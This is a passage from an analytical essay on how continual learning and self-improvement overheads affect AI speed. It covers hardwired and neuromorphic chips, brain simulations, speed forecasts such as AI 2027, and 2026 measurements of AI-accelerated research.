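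*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that every kind of self-improvement depends on a reliable way to tell better from worse. Training on a system's own output works in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but deteriorates where it can't. A coding agent can run a test suite in minutes, while a law firm might need months to learn whether a new way of drafting contracts prevents disputes, and faster chips would barely shorten that wait.

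Most of these systems change themselves between tasks, so users can keep working with the old version until the new one is ready. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an exception, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it repairs software. The user has to wait while it writes a tool, but the tool may shorten the rest of the job. If writing a search tool takes two minutes and the tool saves 30 seconds per search, the agent saves time overall if it searches at least five times.

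## Whether the fastest hardware has to be rigid

The models and agents that edited themselves all ran on programmable chips, which switch tasks when someone loads a new program. A chip built for one task is faster at that task. If the difference were large enough, a machine could not have both the speed of fixed circuits and the ability to change.

### Why fixed circuits are faster

To add two numbers, a processor fetches an instruction, works out that it means "add", finds the numbers, moves them to the adding circuit and stores the result. The Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that one instruction on a simple processor took about 70 picojoules of energy, while the addition itself took about 0.1. Fetching the numbers from a separate memory chip took more than a thousand picojoules. A circuit that only adds needs no instructions, and short wires can carry its result straight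 to the next step. Saving energy also helps speed, because a chip can get rid of only so much heat and can do more operations at once if each wastes less energy.

Hameed, Horowitz and colleagues compared fixed and general-purpose chips for video compression in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (2010). A fixed chip used 500 times less energy than four general processors. The researchers then modified the processors in stages. Features that help many kinds of program, such as applying one operation to several numbers at once, made them 10 times faster. Adding large circuits for particular steps of video compression made them another 25 times faster, so they matched the fixed chip's speed while using no more than three times its energy. The modified processors were still programmable, but they were this fast only at compressing video.

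Reconfigurable chips, known as FPGAs, are a compromise. They contain a grid of small logic blocks whose connections the owner can change after manufacture. Kuon and Rose, in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (2007), compared them with fixed chips on circuits made of basic logic. The FPGAs took up about 35 times the area and used about 14 times the power, but they were only three to four times slower. A buyer can make up for the extra area by buying more chips. The chips in the study are now old, and newer designs may have different ratios.

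### A language model built into a chip

In February 2026 the Toronto start-up Taalas unveiled the HC1, a chip with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuitry. Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic calls this "total specialization", and in *The path to ubiquitous AI* he gives the chip's speed as 17,000 tokens a second for each user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 in the site's own trial of the company's public chatbot.

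At 17,000 tokens a second, each token takes 59 microseconds, so each of the model's 32 layers takes less than two microseconds. On an A100, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds. Most of the gain comes from not moving the weights. At four bits each, 8 billion weights fill 4 gigabytes, and a chip that read them from memory 17,000 times a second would need a bandwidth of 68,000 gigabytes a second, about 33 times the A100's. According to Electronics For You, doing the calculation where the weights are stored cuts the distance data travels from millimetres to nanometres.

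The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes two kinds of memory on the chip. Mask ROM, which the factory sets permanently, holds the model's weights. Bajic says a single ROM transistor can both store four bits and do the multiplication that goes with them, but Taalas hasn't revealed how. SRAM, ordinary fast memory that the chip can rewrite, holds the keys and values of the current conversation and any add-on weights.

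Writable memory takes up far more of the chip than frozen weights do. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit, so a four-bit weight needs 24 transistors, not counting the multiplying circuit. Storing all 8 billion weights that way would take 192 billion transistors, and the HC1 has 53 billion. Freezing the weights lets the whole model fit on one chip, so no layer has to wait for data from outside.

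### How much speed the fixed weights add

Leading models typically generate about 50 tokens a second, so the HC1 is roughly 340 times faster. But Llama 3.1 8B is a very small model, and it runs quickly on programmable chips too. The table compares the same model on different hardware. The B200 and HC1 figures come from ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200*, and the others come from heise online. According to Taalas's product page, the company measured the B200 and HC1 itself, while Artificial Analysis measured the Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras systems.

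| Hardware | Weights | Tokens a second per user | HC1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Writable | 230 | 74 times |
| Nvidia B200 | Writable | 594 | 29 times |
| Groq | Writable | 609 | 28 times |
| SambaNova | Writable | 916 | 19 times |
| Cerebras | Writable | 1,936 | 8.8 times |
| Taalas HC1 | Fixed | 16,960 | – |

The 340-fold difference splits into three parts:

16,960 ÷ 50 = (230 ÷ 50) × (1,936 ÷ 230) × (16,960 ÷ 1,936) = 4.6 × 8.4 × 8.8

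The factor of 4.6 comes from running a small model on an ordinary graphics processor instead of a leading model on whatever hardware its developer uses. It is only a rough measure of the effect of model size, because the number of users sharing a chip also affects it. The factor of 8.4 comes from switching to a programmable chip that keeps its memory close to its arithmetic circuits. Only the last factor, 8.8, involves fixing the weights in place.

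When versions of Llama 3.1 were tested on the same hardware, the smaller ones ran faster, but by less than the difference in size. According to TechPowerUp, Artificial Analysis measured over 1,800 tokens a second for the 8-billion-weight version on Cerebras chips in August 2024, and over 446 for the 70-billion-weight version. The smaller model was about four times as fast with about a ninth of the weights. *High Gear for Llama 3.1 405B* reports 998 tokens a second for the 8-billion-weight version on SambaNova's system and 132 for the 405-billion-weight version, so the smaller model was less than eight times as fast with about a fiftieth of the weights.

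Even the factor of 8.8 isn't all due to hardwiring, because the HC1 also stores its weights less precisely. Cerebras ran the model at 16-bit precision, while the HC1 uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights. If reading the weights took up all of a programmable chip's time, cutting them from 16 bits to 4 would make it four times faster, leaving a factor of only 2.2 due to hardwiring. Reading the weights takes only part of a real chip's time, so the true factor is probably between 2.2 and 8.8.

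Bajic acknowledges that the rounding makes the model's answers worse, although Taalas hasn't said by how much. Taalas plans to use a standard 4-bit format in the next generation of the chip, which Bajic expects to fix the problem. The loss in quality comes from the number format, so it would also occur on a programmable chip using the same format.

The Cerebras chip is 57 times the size of an Nvidia H100 (Willison, 2024, *28th August 2024*), and the H100 is about as big as the HC1. The HC1 is therefore nearly nine times faster for one user with a small fraction of the silicon. Bajic says it costs 20 times less to build and uses a tenth of the power. As in the older studies, rigidity reduces hardware costs more than it reduces waiting time.

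Programmable chips can also improve after manufacture. In August 2024, Cerebras ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama at about 450 tokens a second. By October, better software had raised that to 2,000 on the same type of chip. A company that had fixed the August design in hardware would have missed that gain, which was half as large as the HC1's lead over Cerebras.

The last factor matters little in a comparison with people. Estimates of human reading speed range from about 5 tokens a second (falkai's *AI baked into silicon*) to 10 (Epoch AI). At 1,936 tokens a second, the programmable system already produces text 190 to 390 times faster than people read.

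### Two months for a new model

Changing the model on a programmable chip means loading new weights. Over a link that carries 32 gigabytes a second, 16 gigabytes of weights load in half a second. Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into working cards. It changes only two of the chip's metal layers and keeps the rest of the design, which is why the job doesn't take years. Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as making it into a reasonable number of chips.

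falkai argues that this delay makes the chips suitable for consumer gadgets but not for the most advanced models, which developers replaced about every six months. On that schedule, a chip would contain the newest model for four months. The Next Platform expected releases to become less frequent, but they have sped up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had a successor by November, so a hardwired Astra would have been out of date at about the time the first cards arrived. An older model may still be good enough for a stable job such as sorting mail.

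Larger models also need several chips. The Next Platform reports that the next generation will fit 20 billion weights on each chip, so a trillion-weight model would need about 50. Each token has to pass through the chips in order, so adding chips lets the system hold a bigger model but doesn't reduce the time each token takes. If a model had 100 layers and each took as long as a layer does on the HC1, it would generate about 5,400 tokens a second. Wider layers and the links between chips would slow it down further, but even a tenth of that speed would be ten times the usual speed of leading models.

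Taalas planned to have a leading model in silicon by the end of 2026. In August 2026, the Korean news report *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* (Kwon, 2026) still described the chips for large models as in preparation. The same month, AMD (2026), which makes processors of both kinds, announced an agreement to buy Taalas. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (Park, 2026) reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, including up to $1.4 billion that depends on conditions being met.

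AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct graphics processors, not to replace programmable chips. Kwon reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects graphics processors to keep most of the market because they can support new models. NVIDIA similarly pairs its Groq 3 LPX, which generates tokens quickly, with more flexible processors that also handle training.

### Chips that learn while they run

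The HC1 is fast partly because its weights don't change. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, show that hardware can be fast even when its connections change all the time.

BrainScaleS-2, developed at Heidelberg University, is the clearest example. Pehle and colleagues describe it in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System with Hybrid Plasticity* (2022). Each chip has 512 artificial neurons and about 131,000 synapses, the connections between them. Each neuron is a small electrical circuit that obeys nearly the same equations as a living neuron's membrane, so the chip doesn't have to calculate the neuron's voltage step by step, as a digital computer would. The circuit's components charge and discharge about a thousand times faster than living cells do, so the network goes through one second of brain activity in about a millisecond. All the neurons run at once, so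 adding more wouldn't slow the others down.

The chip's neurons keep running while it learns. A sensor in each synapse records how closely the spikes arriving there match the spikes that the receiving neuron sends out. Two small processors on the chip read these records and adjust the strengths of the synapses, following a program that researchers can change. If each processor updated 128 synapses at a time and took 100 clock cycles per batch, at 250 million cycles a second, the two would update the whole chip in about 0.2 milliseconds, which is 0.2 seconds of simulated time. Each synapse would then be updated about five times per simulated second, while the chip kept its thousandfold speed.

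This flexibility may have made the second BrainScaleS generation ten times slower than the first. The first ran about 10,000 times faster than biology but had a much narrower choice of learning rules. The two generations also differ in other ways, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much programmable learning slows the hardware.

The tasks have been simple. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (Wunderlich et al., 2019) describes a prototype with 32 neurons that learned to play a version of Pong. The network received a reward when it placed its paddle close to the ball, and the chip strengthened the connections that had led to the reward. It learned at least ten times faster than a simulation of the same network on an ordinary processor, and used about a thousandth of the energy. Other researchers have trained BrainScaleS-2 to recognise handwritten digits with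 about 97% accuracy, but an ordinary computer calculated the changes to the connection strengths.

Intel's Loihi chip, from 2018, also has learning rules that programmers can set. In *Rapid Online Learning and Robust Recall in a Neuromorphic Olfactory Circuit* (2020), Imam and Cleland trained it to recognize ten smells from the readings of 72 chemical sensors. It learned each smell from a single example and didn't forget the earlier ones.

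These chips show that hardware does not have to be rigid to be fast. They provide much less evidence about general intelligence, since 512 neurons are about six billionths of the number in a human brain. A larger system would need many chips, and signals between them would have to travel fast enough for neurons that run a thousand times faster than biological ones. A delay of 10 microseconds between two chips amounts to 10 milliseconds in the network's own time, which matches the delay of some of the slower signals in a real brain.

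### How fast computers can simulate a brain

The size of a simulated network greatly affects how fast software can run it. In 2013, Japan's K supercomputer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. Its 82,944 processors simulated 1.73 billion neurons, about 2% of the number in a human brain, and 10.4 trillion synapses. Later simulations have been much faster, but mostly of smaller networks.

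| System | Year | Network | Time for one second of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| K supercomputer | 2013 | 1.73 billion neurons | 40 minutes |
| neuroAIx (reconfigurable chips) | 2023 | About 77,000 neurons | 0.05 seconds |
| Fugaku supercomputer | 2025 | About 9 million detailed neurons | 32 seconds |
| BrainScaleS-2 (one chip) | 2022 | 512 neurons | 0.001 seconds |

Kauth and colleagues built the neuroAIx system in Aachen, and it simulates a square millimetre of cortex 20 times faster than real time. It uses FPGAs, so the owner can reconfigure it for another model. The Fugaku run simulated an entire mouse cortex. It modelled the electrical behaviour of different parts of each neuron, which takes far more arithmetic than treating a neuron as a single point, so its 32 seconds are not directly comparable with the other times.

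The synapses in the Aachen model have fixed strengths. Letting them change would slow the simulation, because each spike would require more work. With a fixed synapse, the computer reads the strength and adds it to the receiving neuron's input. If the synapse learns from the timing of spikes, the computer also has to write back the new strength and update the synapse again when the receiving neuron fires. If this tripled the traffic to memory, and memory limited the speed, the simulation would run about seven times faster than real time instead of 20, and the K computer's 40 minutes would become two hours.

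### What a small writable part can learn

A chip like the HC1 has room for only a small amount of learning. Based on its published specifications, the HC1 would have 45 billion transistors left if each of its 8 billion fixed weights took one. Even if all of those were SRAM, they would hold about 0.94 gigabytes. A conversation takes 131,072 bytes per token at two bytes per number, so the chip could keep at most about 7,000 tokens in memory, or perhaps 20 pages. More compact number formats would fit more tokens, but the chip also needs transistors for other work.

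Add-on weights have to fit in the same space. Each 16-bit add-on weight takes 96 transistors, compared with one for a fixed weight. A set of 42 million add-on weights would need about 4 billion transistors, half as many as the entire frozen model, despite having only half a percent as many weights. In-Place Test-Time Training would use 352 million fast weights for a model of this size, which would need 34 billion transistors. They would just fit, but would leave room for a conversation of only about 1,800 tokens.

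A typical add-on can easily shift a model towards a law firm's house style, but teaching the model a kind of reasoning that its frozen layers can't do is much harder. The add-on passes its correction through a bottleneck of 16 numbers in each matrix, where the original handles 4,096, and the new reasoning may need more changes than the bottleneck can carry. The newsletter writer kaitchup is therefore too optimistic in saying, in *Taalas HC1*, that large add-on sets give someone skilled at tuning them "endless possibilities".

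Capacity for facts is less of a problem. Allen-Zhu and Li found in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024) that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per weight after seeing each fact many times in training. At that rate, 42 million add-on weights could hold 84 million bits, or 840,000 facts of 100 bits each. Add-on weights may well store less, but even a tenth of that would cover the clients and cases of a large firm.

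In principle a frozen core could do more than this, since Cotter and Conwell proved that a network with fixed weights can imitate one that learns. But the proof assumes that the network has enough room for the signals that replace the changing weights. On the HC1, those signals would have to fit into the same 0.94 gigabytes. A frozen core with a small writable part can therefore learn the details of a job, or a new rule from a few examples, but it probably can't keep acquiring new skills for years.

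Speed does make one kind of learning easier, the kind stored in separate add-on weights for each user. These weights make batching less efficient on a graphics processor, but according to The Next Platform, the HC1 doesn't need batching to be fast. It could load one user's add-on weights, answer, and then load the next user's. Over the same link of 32 gigabytes a second, loading 84 megabytes of add-on weights takes 2.6 milliseconds, while generating a 500-token reply takes 29. Switching users would add about 9% to the wait.

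A company could also divide the work between the two kinds of hardware, much as AMD plans to combine them. The fixed chip would answer users, and graphics processors would train new add-on sets from the day's records. When the model had to learn something that no add-on set could hold, the company could retrain all the weights and run the new version on programmable chips. At the speeds measured for Llama 3.1 8B, users would get about a ninth as many tokens per second until a new fixed chip arrived two months later.

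## What the overhead does to forecasts

A threefold learning overhead would almost erase the speed advantage of a machine that works three times faster than a person. A machine that works a million times faster would lose two-thirds of its advantage but still do a year of human thinking in under two minutes. Forecasters have assumed speeds at both ends of this range, so the effect of the overhead on a forecast depends first on the assumed speed.

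### The speeds that forecasters assume

The largest forecasts of AI thinking speed come from comparing signal speeds. Light travels 300 million metres a second and the fastest nerve signals about 150, a ratio of two million. Some forecasters conclude that a brain copied into a computer could think two million times faster than a person, which would fit a year of thought into 16 seconds. The ratio leaves out the time the computer needs to compute each signal. People who use the figure accept that the first such copy might run no faster than the original brain.

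In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala gives learning a larger role, starting from research on human experts. An experienced firefighter recognises a type of fire and knows at once what to do, while a novice has to reason through the options and often chooses badly. Knowledge saves thinking time, but people acquire it through practice with good feedback. Weather forecasters get that feedback daily and become skilled, while parole officers get little and mostly don't become skilled. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than a parole officer would wait just as long to find out whether a released prisoner reoffended. Sotala still concludes that nobody can rule out a rapid rise to superhuman ability.

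*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, uses much lower speeds. In March 2027 its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, which match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September it has 300,000 copies of a successor that thinks at about 50 times human speed, so they get through a year of work every week. The company also retrains its AI on new data every day, which uses some of its computing power but never requires the copies to stop working.

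In the same group's November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They extend recent trends, rather than starting from a thinking speed, and predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The group's earlier *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how they calibrate their main model with measured task lengths, the speed-up programmers get from AI, and revenue.

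None of the speeds in these forecasts is reduced to account for learning. The November forecast includes whatever overhead today's systems carry, because that overhead has already slowed the progress it extrapolates. But it would not include any new overhead that appears only when systems start retaining what they learn on the job.

### Putting in the measured overheads

The formula for a machine's net advantage, S ÷ ((1 − f) + f × k), gives the size of the missing deduction. Two values of k, 1.35 for BETA and 28.4 for CoTTA, come from measurements of image classifiers that adapt during use. A third value, 3, comes from the arithmetic of training a whole network. The raw advantages (S) in the table and the shares of the work that learning slows (f) are all assumed. The lowest raw advantage compares GPT-6 Astra's average of 19 minutes per task at maximum effort with an assumed hour for a person.

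| Raw advantage (assumed) | All work 1.35 times slower | All work 3 times slower | All work 28.4 times slower | A fifth of the work 28.4 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 22 | 10 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 37 | 17 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 7,400 | 3,300 | 350 | 1,500 |
| 2 million | 1.5 million | 670,000 | 70,000 | 310,000 |

The results range from a tenth of human speed to 1.5 million times human speed. Most of that spread comes from the raw advantage, which varies by a factor of about 600,000, while the overhead varies by a factor of 21. A forecaster who wants a better estimate should therefore check the assumed thinking speed first. Overheads from image classifiers also may not apply to an AI that does research, and nobody has published a measured overhead for one that changes its weights as it works.

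With a threefold overhead, the 300,000 copies in *AI 2027* would need three weeks instead of one to do a year of work. With CoTTA's overhead, they would need about 30 weeks. If the learning could run on separate chips, the company could instead run fewer copies at full speed. At a threefold overhead, the same hardware would support 100,000 copies. The total work would be the same either way, but only the smaller group would finish a long chain of steps as quickly as before.

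### How long falling prices take to absorb an overhead

If the price of running AI keeps falling, a system that learns will eventually cost no more than one that doesn't learn costs today. The wait is:

years = log(overhead) ÷ log(factor by which the price falls each year)

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier et al., 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. The elevenfold fall in the price of a chess game over nine months is a more recent but rougher figure, equivalent to about 25-fold a year. The last row of the table uses the growth in the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's processors from 2012 to 2022, because reading weights from memory often limits serial speed.

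| What improves | Improvement per year | Absorbs 3-fold | Absorbs 10-fold | Absorbs 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, slowest test | 9-fold | 6 months | 13 months | 25 months |
| Price of a chess game | 25-fold | 4 months | 9 months | 17 months |
| Price, median test | 50-fold | 3 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.33-fold | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |

On price alone, even a hundredfold overhead would delay a forecast by only about one to two years. This assumes that learning gets cheaper as quickly as running a model does, which is uncertain because some price cuts come from sharing one set of weights among many users. It also assumes that buyers are content with today's abilities, but in practice they spend the savings on better models and heavier use. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers'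 usage, valued at list prices, had recently been growing at that rate. A company whose budget doubles every month could pay for a threefold overhead after seven weeks, though no budget can grow that fast for long.

Falling prices do not by themselves shorten the wait for an answer. The price of AI work of a given quality has fallen many times over since January 2024, but leading models still generate about 50 tokens a second.

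Cheaper tokens let more customers pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode costs twice as much and is up to 2.5 times faster, a speedup not quite large enough to offset a threefold overhead. OpenAI's service on Cerebras chips runs at up to 14 times the standard speed, which would easily offset a threefold overhead but not CoTTA's 28-fold overhead. Models can also finish a whole task sooner by taking fewer steps, even when token speed stays the same.

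### A delay or a ceiling

A fixed overhead moves a forecast to a later date. An overhead that grows as the system becomes more general could stop the forecast from ever coming true. Suppose raw speed grows by a factor g each year and the overhead by a factor h:

net advantage after t years = (S ÷ k) × (g ÷ h)^t

Without any overhead, a machine that starts 10 times faster than a person and doubles in speed every year would be 50 times faster after 2.3 years (all of the starting speeds, growth rates and overheads here are assumed). A fixed threefold overhead would extend this to 3.9 years without changing the machine's yearly rate of improvement. If the overhead starts at threefold and grows by half each year, the wait is 9.4 years. If it doubles every year, it cancels each gain in speed, and the machine stays 3.3 times faster than a person.

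The main unknown is h, which no one has measured for a system with thousands of skills. It would stay close to 1 if replaying a small fixed share of old material always protected old skills. If a system had to practise or retest every skill after each lesson, h would depend on how fast the system added skills. Even then, the ceiling would apply only to a single system that kept adding skills, and a developer could avoid it by dividing the skills among several specialist systems.

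### Many copies that share what one has learned

Developers can also get more work done with many copies, even if each copy is slow. Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, counts copying and the transfer of skills among the advantages that digital minds would have over people. A thousand trainee lawyers must each learn a new procedure for themselves. If one AI learned it, its owner could load the changed weights into all the others. When one copy learns and n copies use the result, the computing per copy grows by:

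shared overhead = 1 + (k − 1) ÷ n

When a thousand copies share CoTTA's overhead, it falls from a factor of 28.4 to only 1.03 per copy. Transferring what was learned takes little time, since a typical add-on set of weights loads in a few milliseconds.

Sharing a lesson reduces the computing needed per copy, but it doesn't help the first copy learn it sooner. If the other copies need the lesson before they can continue, they all have to wait. A thousand copies could each try to learn a different lesson at once, but their changes to the weights may conflict, and someone has to merge and test them. Written notes are easier to combine, but they give every copy more text to read.

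Some work also has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must be done one after another (an assumed figure), a thousand copies finish it only about 10 times faster than one copy, and a million copies do no better. *AI 2027* allows for this. In March of its scenario, the 200,000 copies speed up the company's progress on algorithms only fourfold, because of bottlenecks and because each additional programmer contributes less.

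The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also includes diminishing returns to parallel labour. Such models commonly raise the number of workers to a power below 1. Assuming a power of 0.5, cutting 300,000 copies to 100,000 to free compute for learning would slow progress by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3. Because each extra copy adds less, a learning overhead does less harm when the developer makes room for it by running fewer copies.

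AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at one company without a shortage of computing. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims that computing limits progress, but that it could still become a limit later.

### Research with general systems in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

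A time horizon measures difficulty, not speed. A model with a 27-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in one hour or in thirty. The length of the horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

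The models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Using data from real work, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, that its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

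These success rates are far below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. The task lengths projected from METR's data are 33 times longer than those OpenAI's agents handle internally and 41 times longer than those Google's agents handle. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Some delegated tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Another possible cause is that a research group's work depends on its own code and past experiments, which an agent with frozen weights has to look up again each time. If so, the lack of lasting learning already makes these systems fail some tasks, instead of slowing their thinking.

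The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak. Dividing the daily spending by the agent hours gives roughly $53 an hour, an imprecise estimate because it divides a median by an average. A threefold overhead would raise that to about $160, which a laboratory might well accept for an agent that remembered its work, and a hundredfold overhead would raise it to about $5,300. OpenAI's staff already value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access.

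More research activity doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI had warned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that its overall pace probably wouldn't keep up with measures such as the number of experiments.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI gives the figure as 1.9 times the historical rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR had no comparison group working without AI. The estimate deserves some weight because METR had unusual access to the company, but it is weak support for the precise dates that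 forecasters have since drawn from it.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and investment. However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported. The October statement is better evidence for the period it covers because it came with measurements and the later one did not, but the situation may have changed in the weeks between.

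The disagreement between the companies is weak evidence about the overhead of learning, because their agents mostly run with frozen weights. The agents learn within a task from the text in their context, and save notes or code for later. Their results already include any delay this causes. The record shows that general systems can do much valuable research without changing their weights on the job, so AI can affect the pace of research without a large learning overhead.

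Much of the lasting learning in 2026 came from training new models. An agent that failed at a task in March did not usually get better at it by working until October. OpenAI's researchers kept using the old models while the company trained newer ones for them. The rise from 23% to 46% therefore includes the benefit of months of training, but not the delay if the agents had stopped work to train.
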